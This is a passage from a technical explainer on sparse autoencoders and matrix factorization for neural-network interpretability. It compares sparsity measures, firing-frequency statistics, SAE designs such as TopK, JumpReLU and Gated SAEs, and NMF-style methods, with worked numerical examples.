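| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

L0 passes the Babies axiom only because Hurley and Rickard count zeros. Appending a zero would not change a count of nonzeros. They also mark L1/L2 as failing the Rising Tide axiom, but this is an algebra error. For codes of a fixed length, Hoyer's measure depends only on L1/L2, so the two must pass or fail that axiom together.

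It is less obvious that kurtosis fails the Robin Hood criterion. Moving 0.01 from the middle coefficient of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest should make the code less sparse, but it raises kurtosis from 0.656 to 0.659.

Hoyer's measure fails Cloning because it depends on the code's length. It gives (4, 0, 0, 0) a value of 1, but (4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) only 0.77. Hurley and Rickard recommend the Gini index, the only one of the fifteen measures to satisfy every axiom. They accept that Cloning is arguable and that it doesn't matter when all codes have the same length.

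Other measures can satisfy the axioms too. The effective number does so once it is divided by N, because cloning a code doubles both numbers and leaves the ratio unchanged, while appending a zero increases only N and lowers the ratio. Lopes's measure at q = 0.1 also satisfies the axioms when divided by N, but it ranks (2, 1, 1, 0) as sparser than (3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the Gini index ranks them the other way. The axioms don't settle this comparison because no series of Robin Hood transfers turns either code into the other.

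The Babies property, by which adding zeros to a code raises its measured sparsity, can be a disadvantage when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose an SAE with 4,096 latents uses 41 of them equally on an input. Hoyer's measure is 0.91 and the Gini index is 0.990. If the SAE had 131,072 latents and all the extra ones stayed at zero, these values would rise to 0.985 and 0.9997, although the description of the input would be the same. L0 and the effective number would both stay at 41, so they are better for this comparison.

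### Sparsity per input and per latent

None of these measures depends on the order of the coefficients, so none can show whether the same latents fire on every input. That requires measuring sparsity per latent, along the rows of Z. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) calls this lifetime sparsity and uses "population sparsity" for sparsity per input. A further property, high dispersal, means that all latents have about the same total activation.

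In matrix factorization, Hoyer's constraint on the coefficients applies to each row, so it makes each latent active on few inputs without directly limiting how many latents are active on one input.

A latent can also activate too rarely. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) imposes lifetime sparsity on image models by keeping only each filter's largest activations in a batch. Without this limit, the model learned local filters that contributed to every image. When the limit was very strict, its features were too rare and diverse to divide images into parts.

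The average L0 equals the sum of all latents' firing frequencies, so two very different dictionaries can have the same average. Take 10,000 latents and an average L0 of 40:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on every input | 0 | 20 |
| Fire on 0.5% of inputs | 0 | 4,000 |
| Fire on 0.4% of inputs | 10,000 | 0 |
| Never fire | 0 | 5,980 |

Both dictionaries could have exactly 40 active latents on every input, as TopK would require. But more than half of dictionary B is unused, and half of its active latents on each input can help identify that input only by how strongly they activate.

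### Firing-frequency histograms

A firing-frequency histogram shows these differences by plotting how many latents fire at each frequency. The frequency axis is logarithmic because the values can range from one in ten million to nearly one. Latents that never fire must be counted separately, because zero has no logarithm.

The number of latents that never fire in a sample depends on the sample's size. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of one million. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) treats a latent as dead during training if it hasn't fired for ten million tokens.

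Many of Bricken and colleagues' histograms have two peaks. For one of their SAEs, the peaks are near frequencies of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. They found almost all latents in the more frequent group interpretable, but almost none in the rarer group, which they named the ultralow density cluster. Firing rarely is therefore not enough to make a latent monosemantic.

In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found that more than half of the latents belonged to such a cluster. Most of these had nearly the same encoder weights, and on one input 95% of them fired at once. That input's L0 must have been far above normal, but an average over many inputs would not show this.

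Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) attributes the cluster to the L1 penalty, which suppresses some latents before they learn a useful direction. Their remaining encoder weights are mostly on neurons that are weakly active on all inputs, so they act as an additional negative bias. The cluster doesn't appear in every SAE. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports a single peak, with the log frequencies roughly normally distributed.

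The latents at the other end of the histogram fire on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that latents firing on more than 10% of tokens reflect something in the model's activations and are not a product of poor training. The researchers took an SAE for layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its frequent latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no frequent latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer latents, the new SAE did learn frequent ones. This result doesn't rule out that the frequent latents are polysemantic.

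Many latents that fire frequently come in pairs with nearly opposite atoms. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, and together they can fire on most tokens. Some frequent latents track a token's distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is a single property that every token has.

Other latents look less monosemantic. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model's output with such latents and had a language model judge which latent's examples each output resembled. For the pairs with the strongest effects, 2–5% of judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. These latents may mark whichever topic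 is current, though they could also represent a general property that is hard to describe.

An SAE can have a better L0 but a worse histogram of how often its latents fire. Anthropic replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, taken from Hurley and Rickard, which hardly penalizes strong activations. At the same L0, the new SAEs preserved more of the language model's performance. But more of their latents fired very often, some on over 10% of tokens, and the latents were much harder to interpret, so Anthropic dropped the method.

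Even with L0 fixed at 32, firing frequencies vary with the training method. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that the median latent fires on 0.43% of tokens in a TopK SAE and on 1.10% in an SAE trained to preserve the language model's output. In an SAE that also uses gradients to learn its latents, the median is 0.24%, but more of its latents fire on over 10% of tokens. With 32 of 8,192 latents active per image, Jacquier and colleagues found that between 0 and 260 latents were dead (never fired), depending on the image model, the dataset and the training penalty.

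### Are activations sparse combinations at all?

A strong enough penalty produces a sparse code for any data, including noise, though with a larger reconstruction error. A low L0 therefore doesn't show that activations are made of a few concepts. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) addressed this by asking whether real activations have sparser codes than data with no sparse structure.

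They fitted a dictionary and nonnegative coefficients to each dataset by minimizing squared error plus λ times L1, with every atom fixed at length 1. They then tried four metrics:

- the average L0;
- the final value of the training loss;
- the average coefficient norm, which is the average L1 divided by the average largest coefficient;
- the normalized loss, which is the training loss divided by λ and by the average largest coefficient.

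For the four codes above, L1 divided by the largest coefficient is 1, 4, 2 and 1.08, so a coefficient of 0.1 also counts as far less than one active concept under this metric. The normalized loss equals the average coefficient norm if the reconstruction is perfect. Otherwise it is higher, because it includes the remaining error.

For the synthetic tests, Deng and colleagues generated 256-dimensional activations from 1,024 random directions, one for each concept. Each concept was present with the same small probability, at a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because the average strength is ½, they took the correct reading to be half the number of concepts present.

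The average coefficient norm and the normalized loss tracked this value up to about 20 and then levelled off, so a reading near that limit could come from much denser data. L0 was too high, partly because the target was chosen so that even a perfect code has an L0 of twice the correct reading. The final loss gives no usable estimate because it changes with the scale of the activations.

They also built three controls without sparse structure: Gaussian noise, noise with random directions but occasional extreme lengths, and vectors whose coordinates all had the same size but random signs. The average coefficient norm and normalized loss clearly separated sparse data from all three. L0 did not reliably separate it from the noise with extreme lengths, and the final loss failed on Gaussian noise.

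These results held when the researchers changed the noise level, the dictionary size or the number of concepts. They weakened when about 20 concepts were active in only 64 dimensions, because such data are hardly sparse.

They then measured the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the model processes it) of several BERT, TinyStories and GPT models. In every model, the normalized loss was much lower than for Gaussian noise. It rose more slowly than the number of dimensions. In four small BERT models, the embeddings were generally the sparsest layer. The activations became less sparse in the following layers, then sparser again near the end.

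The pattern by layer is less certain than the overall result. The metrics are independent of scale only if λ grows in proportion to the activations, but for BERT the researchers used a fixed λ within each model because adjusting it took too much computation. If activations are larger in some layers than in others, that could explain part of the pattern. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found a partly similar pattern, with the fewest active neurons in the first two layers and a peak in the first half of the network. But that model was trained with an L1 penalty on its own neurons, so the result only weakly supports a pattern in dictionary codes.

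The Gaussian control is also quite easy to beat, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. This can make them easier to reconstruct with few atoms even if they contain no separate concepts. Gaussian noise with the same variances and correlations as the activations would be a stricter test.

Later work casts more doubt on what sparsity reveals about a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained models'. The clear exception was a control that gave each token a new Gaussian vector every time it appeared.

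A random network can therefore have activations that a sparse code fits well, perhaps because the text itself is sparse and the network preserves that sparsity. Latents from the random models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens in every layer. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts.

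This weakens the evidence from BERT's later layers, where the same tokens recur across many sentences. It doesn't affect the embedding result in the same way, because an untrained model's embeddings are usually Gaussian noise, so comparing trained embeddings with them tests for structure acquired in training.

Sparsity in the connections between latents distinguishes trained networks from random ones more clearly. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much a slight change in each latent before a computation changes each latent after it. These matrices were always substantially sparser for trained networks than for random ones, even with ordinary SAEs trained without a penalty on the Jacobian.

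## Imposing sparsity in a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's encoder computes the whole code in one pass, so either its training or its activation function has to make most coefficients zero. The first SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty, which also makes the remaining coefficients too small. Later designs avoid this by determining which latents are active separately from how strongly each is active.

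### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation vector a, the standard SAE computes a code z and a reconstruction â:

**z = ReLU(W(a − b_dec) + b_enc)**

**â = Dz + b_dec**

The encoder weights W have one row per latent, b_enc has one bias per latent, and b_dec is the constant vector added to every reconstruction. A latent's reading is its weighted sum plus its bias, before the ReLU. The loss for one activation vector is

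**‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ**

The first term adds up the squared differences over all neurons. The second is the L1 penalty. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of activation vectors, usually a few thousand.
2. Compute their codes, their reconstructions and the average loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss.
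4. Move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Rescale each atom to length 1.

For an active latent with atom dᵢ, the gradient with respect to its coefficient is λ − 2dᵢ·(a − â). The penalty lowers every active coefficient at the same rate, whatever its size. The reconstruction term raises a coefficient if the residual a − â has a positive dot product with its atom. An inactive latent gets no gradient, so one that is inactive on every input stops learning.

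Suppose an SAE has one neuron and one latent. The atom and the encoder weight are both 1, the encoder bias starts at 0, b_dec stays at 0, and λ is 0.4. An activation of 1 gets a coefficient of 1, so the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.4. The gradient is 0.4 for both the encoder weight and its bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of plain gradient descent changes the weight to 0.96 and the bias to −0.04, so the coefficient drops to 0.92. The reconstruction is now slightly wrong, but the loss has fallen to 0.0064 + 0.368 ≈ 0.374.

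### Why atoms have unit length

Step 5 keeps training from lowering the L1 penalty just by lengthening the atoms. In the example, an atom of length 10 would cut the penalty from 0.4 to 0.04 without changing the reconstruction. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained SAEs on the language model Llama-3.1-8B and reset their atoms to length 1 after every batch. Rescaling is unnecessary if the penalty weights each coefficient by its atom's length, as in λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

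*Llama Scope* rescales its atoms even though its SAEs use TopK, which has no L1 penalty that longer atoms could reduce. Unit length is still useful because TopK ranks latents by their coefficients, and when all atoms have length 1, a coefficient equals the length of the vector that its latent adds to the reconstruction.

### How the L1 penalty shrinks coefficients

Training doesn't stop at 0.92. If the correct coefficient is x, the SAE minimises

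**(x − z)² + λz**

The derivative, −2(x − z) + λ, is zero at z = x − λ/2. For x = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best coefficient is 0.8, with a loss of 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. The SAE underestimates the concept's strength, an error called shrinkage, even though it could reconstruct the activation perfectly.

If x is below λ/2, the best coefficient is zero. The same λ determines both which coefficients become zero and how much the others shrink. Coefficients for weak concepts shrink proportionally more. With λ = 0.4, a coefficient of 5 falls by 4% to 4.8, while one of 0.3 falls by two thirds to 0.1.

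Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in trained SAEs by dividing the average of ‖â‖² by the average of â·a. This ratio is 1 without shrinkage and 0.8 in the example. It was below 1 for SAEs with an L1 penalty and fell further as λ rose.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested for shrinkage by fixing the dictionary and the set of active latents, then finding the coefficients that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the encoder's own coefficients for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not for TopK SAEs.

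Correcting the coefficients after training isn't enough. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of an L1 SAE and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the L1 SAE and their own design, so the L1 penalty probably also leads to worse directions.

### Gated SAEs

That design, the Gated SAE, computes two readings for each latent:

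**g = W(a − b_dec) + b_gate**

**r = s ⊙ W(a − b_dec) + b_mag**

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and s holds one positive scale per latent. The coefficient zᵢ is ReLU(rᵢ) if gᵢ is positive, and zero otherwise. The gate g determines whether a latent is active, and r determines how strongly it activates. Because g and r share the weights W, the design adds only two parameters per latent.

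The L1 penalty, λ Σ ReLU(gᵢ), applies only to the gate. The gate's on/off decision has no useful gradient, so the reconstruction loss can't train it. A third loss term therefore penalizes errors in reconstructing the activation from the positive gate readings, using a frozen copy of the decoder. Letting this term update the real decoder made the results worse.

The extra reconstruction adds about 50% to the compute for each training step, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. The Gated SAEs still did better on a one-layer model, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma-7B. At many sites, they preserved the same share of the language model's performance with half the L0.

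Gated latents were not clearly more interpretable. Raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from scored each of 342 latents as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or uninterpretable (0). Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval of 0 to 0.26.

### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings for each input and sets the rest to zero:

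**z = TopK(W(a − b_dec))**

The loss needs only the reconstruction term. This removes the cause of shrinkage and lets the analyst choose L0 directly instead of trying values of λ. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports better reconstruction than with an L1 penalty at the same L0, and that the margin grows with the number of latents.

One drawback is that latents outside the top k get no gradient from the reconstruction loss. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of the paper's experiments. Two changes reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents. The encoder weights start as the transpose of the dictionary, and an auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others.

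The SAE also adapts to the k used in training, so reconstruction gets worse if the analyst later keeps many more than k latents. Adding one eighth of the loss with 4k latents to the training loss fixes this, but makes reconstruction with k latents slightly less accurate.

TopK's most basic limitation is that it gives every input the same number of active latents, however many concepts the input contains. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest readings across a batch of n inputs, so the average L0 is still k but individual inputs can have more or fewer active latents. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act like a penalty on each active latent: TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch.

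After training, an input's code shouldn't depend on which other inputs are in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, the smallest coefficient kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses exact selection in training and a threshold afterwards.

In one BatchTopK SAE, the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were start-of-text markers, which carry little information. With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. The researchers did not test whether its latents were easier to interpret than TopK's.

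### JumpReLU

A latent often has a small positive reading when its concept is absent, such as the 0.31 in the layer with five concepts spaced around a circle. A bias of −0.31 removes this false reading but also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69.

JumpReLU sets readings below a threshold θ to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With a threshold of 0.4, the false reading becomes 0 and the correct one stays at 1. The same threshold fails for a concept of strength 2, because the false reading is then 0.62.

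Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train a separate threshold for each latent with the loss

**‖a − â‖² + λ L0**

The penalty counts active latents, so it doesn't depend on the size of their coefficients. In the one-latent example, keeping the coefficient adds λ to the loss and setting it to zero adds x², so the best threshold is √λ. For λ = 0.4, the threshold is about 0.63, and a coefficient of 1 stays at 1.

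The difficulty is in learning the thresholds. A tiny change in a threshold usually changes no coefficient, so the ordinary gradient is zero. But averaged over all inputs, raising a threshold drops some coefficients that were just above it. The gradient of the average loss is

**(E[2θᵢ dᵢ·(a − â) | reading = θᵢ] − λ) pᵢ(θᵢ)**

The expected value measures how much these coefficients help the reconstruction, λ is how much the sparsity penalty falls when one is dropped, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of readings at the threshold. Training estimates this gradient from the inputs whose readings fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if the window is too wide.

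With a fixed λ, the analyst learns L0 only after training. Bussmann and colleagues set λ to 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 to roughly match the sparsity of TopK SAEs with k = 16, 32 and 64 on GPT-2 Small. *Jumping Ahead* also gives a penalty that pushes L0 toward a chosen target, λ(L0/target − 1)².

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents preserved the model's performance at least as well as TopK and Gated SAEs at the same L0. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These made up less than 0.06% of all latents, but that could be almost 80 latents, which together would account for about 8 or more of the active latents on an average token.

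The comparison with BatchTopK is less clear. BatchTopK did better on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B it had lower reconstruction error at every k tested, but it preserved the model's performance better only at k = 16.

### Two activations under four constraints

Suppose a layer has four neurons and four latents, and each atom lies along one neuron. The readings, before any bias, are then simply the activations. This layer has no superposition, so any differences between the codes come from the constraints. Take the activations (1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.1, 0.05, 0):

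| Constraint | Code for input 1 | Squared error | Code for input 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.4 | (0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.13 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.0525 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (1.0, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.10 | (1.0, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.0025 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | (1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0) | 0.01 | (1.0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.0125 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.25 | (1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0) | 0.01 | (1.0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.0125 |

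All four constraints give an average L0 of 2. L1 and JumpReLU select the same latents, but shrinkage makes the error on input 1 thirteen times as large under L1 as under JumpReLU. TopK drops the 0.3 from input 1 and keeps the 0.1 in input 2. If the 0.1 is interference, the second latent fires for a concept absent from the input. A Gated SAE can produce the same codes as JumpReLU, because sharing W between its two readings makes it mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

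A lower error at the same L0 doesn't mean that the latents are more monosemantic. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent but reveal nothing about concepts. In *Jumping Ahead*, human raters judged 405 latents from TopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs and found the three types similarly interpretable.

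### The first comparisons with neurons

The early evidence that SAE latents are easier to interpret than neurons dates from 2023, when SAEs still used an L1 penalty. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a 512-coordinate vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. The main comparison used 1,024 latents. The encoder and decoder shared weights.

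They compared 150 latents per layer with the residual stream's coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. GPT-4 described each latent or direction, and GPT-3.5 predicted its activations from that description. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

SAE latents scored highest in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Scores varied widely between latents. The first five in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the fifth was for legal terms and court cases.

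In another, more direct test of sparsity, they changed a name in a sentence and counted how many latents they had to edit to make Pythia-410M respond as if it had read the changed sentence. This took fewer edits with sparse dictionaries than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty had no advantage over principal components.

Bricken and colleagues compared 4,096 latents with the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model. One of the researchers rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The ranges covered weak as well as strong activations, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when one sees only their strongest examples. Scores above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the rater couldn't suggest what the median neuron represented.

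They also had a language model judge, from a description of each unit, which next tokens the unit makes more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful evidence because the SAE was not trained on the units' effects on the output.

Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the MLP block's contribution to lowering the loss, so the interpretable latents did not account for everything the block does. The latents were trained to be sparse, but there were also eight times as many of them as neurons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity. Neurons in larger models may not score so low, since Cammarata found that most neuron poles in Qwen3-32B had one main function.

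### Which concepts each encoder can separate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each type of SAE can find only concepts with a certain geometry. It describes the encoder as a projection, which replaces the readings with the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, the set is all vectors without negative entries, and TopK further limits it to vectors with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones, which switches latents on or off.

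A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can be monosemantic only if such a boundary separates its concept from all the others. Suppose three concepts have activations at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third point is halfway between the other two, so whichever side of a flat boundary it is on, at least one of the others is there too, and no ReLU or JumpReLU latent can fire for the third concept alone.

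TopK can separate these concepts because it keeps only the k latents with the highest readings. With k = 1 and an atom of length 1 pointing at each concept, the third latent has the highest reading at (0.5, 0.5), with 0.71 against 0.5 for the other two. At (1, 0), the first latent has the highest reading, with 1 against 0.71 for the third. But if the encoder has no bias, TopK can't separate concepts that differ only in strength, because tripling a centred activation triples every reading and the same latents stay highest. TopK also keeps the same number of latents for every concept, even if some concepts need more than others.

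The researchers tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each representing one concept. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a latent fires on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 for a concept that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 for one it couldn't. TopK did only moderately well on both.

In a second test, the clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the more complex clusters.

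They also designed an encoder called SpaDE, which gives each latent a point in activation space and activates the latents whose points are closest to the input. It reached an F1 score of 1 on both concepts in the first test. On activations of the image model DINOv2, its best latents were perfect for four of ten image classes. SpaDE itself assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it can split one concept among overly specialised latents.

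These tests assume that each input contains only one concept. If concepts can be added together, an activation of (0.5, 0.5) may be the first two concepts at half strength, in which case a ReLU SAE is right to activate both latents. The results therefore matter most for concepts that exclude one another or take up several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

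The study didn't include BatchTopK, but the same reasoning applies to it. Like JumpReLU, it can vary the number of active latents per input. Its latents also have flat boundaries once a fixed threshold replaces the top-k selection after training.

### Adding a penalty to TopK

TopK makes the code sparse but places few demands on the readings it discards. A latent can have a moderate reading on many unrelated inputs and sometimes reach the top k. Jacquier and colleagues tried to prevent this with two alternative penalties on the readings after the ReLU but before the selection:

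- The off-support L1 penalty adds up the readings that TopK discards.
- The L1/L2 penalty is the L1/L2 ratio of all the readings, so it favours a few large readings over many moderate ones.

For input 1 in the earlier example, with k = 2, the off-support penalty is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the L1/L2 penalty is about 1.64, both before multiplying by λ.

They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image models: CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images. Their main measure was the Monosemanticity Score, which is higher if the images that activate a latent resemble one another. These are the mean scores at k = 32:

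| Image model | Dataset | TopK alone | With off-support L1 | With L1/L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP | Open Images | 0.416 | 0.445 | 0.425 |
| SigLIP2 | ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2 | Open Images | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.538 |
| ViT | ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| ViT | Open Images | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.265 |

The gains were large for the ViT (37% and 20% on ImageNet) but small or absent for SigLIP2. Reconstruction stayed about the same or improved. Since k was fixed, L0 could not have shown these differences.

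The score measures similarity using the same image model whose outputs the SAE decomposes, so image labels provide a more independent check. For the ViT on ImageNet, an average of 24% of the images that activated a latent belonged to the latent's most common class. The off-support penalty raised this to 38%, and the L1/L2 penalty raised it to 31%.

The L1/L2 penalty also concentrates the code in the strongest latents, so the reconstruction degrades less if the analyst keeps fewer than k latents after training. The off-support penalty lacks this benefit because it hardly changes the coefficients that TopK keeps.

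Both penalties skip latents that TopK doesn't select for any input in the batch. Such latents get no gradient from the reconstruction, so a penalty could only push them towards zero. When the researchers removed this exemption for the off-support penalty, the number of dead latents for CLIP on Open Images at k = 32 rose from 40 to 2,514.

They also tried an L1 penalty on both the selected and discarded readings. As λ rose, reconstruction got worse much faster than with the off-support penalty, and the best Monosemanticity Score was lower. All these experiments used image models, so the penalties remain untested on language models.

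## Imposing sparsity in matrix factorization

Matrix factorization adjusts every entry of D and Z freely, without an encoder, until DZ is close to A, so an analyst can constrain either matrix directly. On the same data, limiting the entries of each atom can give very different atoms from limiting the coefficients.

### Nonnegative matrix factorization

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) looks for nonnegative matrices D and Z that minimise the squared error ‖A − DZ‖², so A must be nonnegative too. Atoms can only be added, so none can cancel another's contribution to the reconstruction. Principal component analysis allows negative values, so it can reconstruct an input as a large amount of one atom minus a large amount of another. Neither coefficient then means much on its own.

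Nonnegativity also produces zeros. If a neuron is inactive on an input, an exact reconstruction can't use any atom that includes that neuron, because no other atom can cancel its contribution. An atom that covers many neurons can therefore be used only on inputs where all of them are active, which favours small atoms that many inputs can share. Hoyer recounts the best-known result, in which Lee and Seung factored face photographs and got atoms for mouths, noses and eyes.

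This sparsity is a side effect that the analyst can't control, and it doesn't always appear. On another set of less well-aligned faces, NMF gave atoms that looked like whole faces. On small patches of natural images, it gave round blobs instead of the edges and lines that image researchers expected.

### Fixing the sparseness of either factor

Hoyer's 2004 method lets the analyst set a target for the sparseness of every atom, of every latent's row of coefficients, or of both. The target is a value of Hoyer's own measure. The algorithm works as follows:

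1. Fill D and Z with random positive numbers.
2. Replace each atom or row that has a target with the nearest nonnegative vector of the required sparseness. Atoms keep their length, and rows get length 1.
3. If D has a target, move it a small step in the direction that lowers the error, D − μ(DZ − A)Zᵀ, and repeat the replacement. If it has none, multiply each entry of D by the matching entry of AZᵀ divided by that of DZZᵀ.
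4. Do the same for Z, with the step Z − μDᵀ(DZ − A) or the ratio of DᵀA to DᵀDZ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling. The software chooses the step size μ.

Step 2 needs a way to find the nearest vector. Take the atom (4, 2, 2, 1), which has length 5 and sum 9. With four entries, Hoyer's measure is 2 minus the sum divided by the length, so this atom scores 0.2. To score 0.6 at the same length, its entries must add up to 7:

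- Subtract 0.5 from each entry, which gives the right sum: (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5).
- Move away from the point where all entries are equal, keeping the sum, until the length is 5 again: (4.62, 1.34, 1.34, −0.30).
- Set the negative entry to zero for good, and repeat with the other three: (4.74, 1.13, 1.13, 0).

In Hoyer's tests this never took more than ten iterations, even for vectors with 10,000 entries.

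Hoyer gives no general rule for which factor should be sparse. A doctor analyzing a matrix with symptoms as rows and patients as columns might assume that each disease is rare but causes many symptoms. In that case, the coefficients should be sparse and the atoms unconstrained. The same should hold for neurons under superposition, which depends on concepts being rare and spreads each one over many neurons.

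Hoyer factorized face photographs with a sparseness of 0.8 on the atoms and got parts of faces. With 0.8 on the coefficients instead, the atoms became whole faces, because each coefficient had to account for more of the image. On the badly aligned faces, raising the sparseness of the atoms from 0.5 to 0.75 turned whole faces into parts. Natural images needed the constraint on the coefficients. With their sparseness set to 0.85 and the atoms unconstrained, the method found edges and lines.

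### K-SVD and earlier factorizations of activations

The classical method with a hard L0 limit is K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006. It allows each input at most s nonzero coefficients, so the limit applies to each column of Z, as in a TopK SAE. The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it keeps the dictionary fixed and uses a greedy search to find a code for each input. Then it takes one atom at a time, subtracts what the other atoms contribute to the inputs that use it, and refits the atom and its coefficients to what remains. The refit leaves out inputs that don't use the atom, so it can't raise L0. K-SVD allows negative coefficients, so it could still represent a legal text about a Monday using a coefficient of −1 for Korean.

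Researchers factored network activations well before SAEs became popular. Deep Feature Factorization (2018) and CRAFT (2023) used NMF on image models, whose activations are nonnegative after a ReLU. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) traces the line of work that includes both. For language, Yun and colleagues (2021) factored BERT's hidden states across its layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their method was close to semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF). Yun and colleagues used the atoms mainly to study how the model represents language, and did not test them by steering its output.

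### How little nonnegative coefficients rule out

Neurons in current language models can have negative activations, so the data has to be made nonnegative before using NMF. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses NMF as a baseline for SAEs on vectors describing the Earth's surface, does this by subtracting each dimension's minimum. But this also moves the zero point, so a neuron that was inactive now counts as active.

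SNMF avoids this by letting the atoms have either sign. But the argument for small atoms then no longer holds, because two atoms with positive coefficients can cancel at a neuron. The remaining constraint, that coefficients be nonnegative, is weak. Gillis and Kumar (2014) prove in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that any factorization with k atoms and coefficients of either sign has an equivalent with k + 1 atoms and no negative coefficients.

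To prove this, we add one more atom, equal to minus the sum of the others. The atoms now add up to zero, like the three atoms for legal text, Monday and Korean, so raising all of an input's coefficients by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction. We can raise them until the lowest one reaches zero, which leaves none negative.

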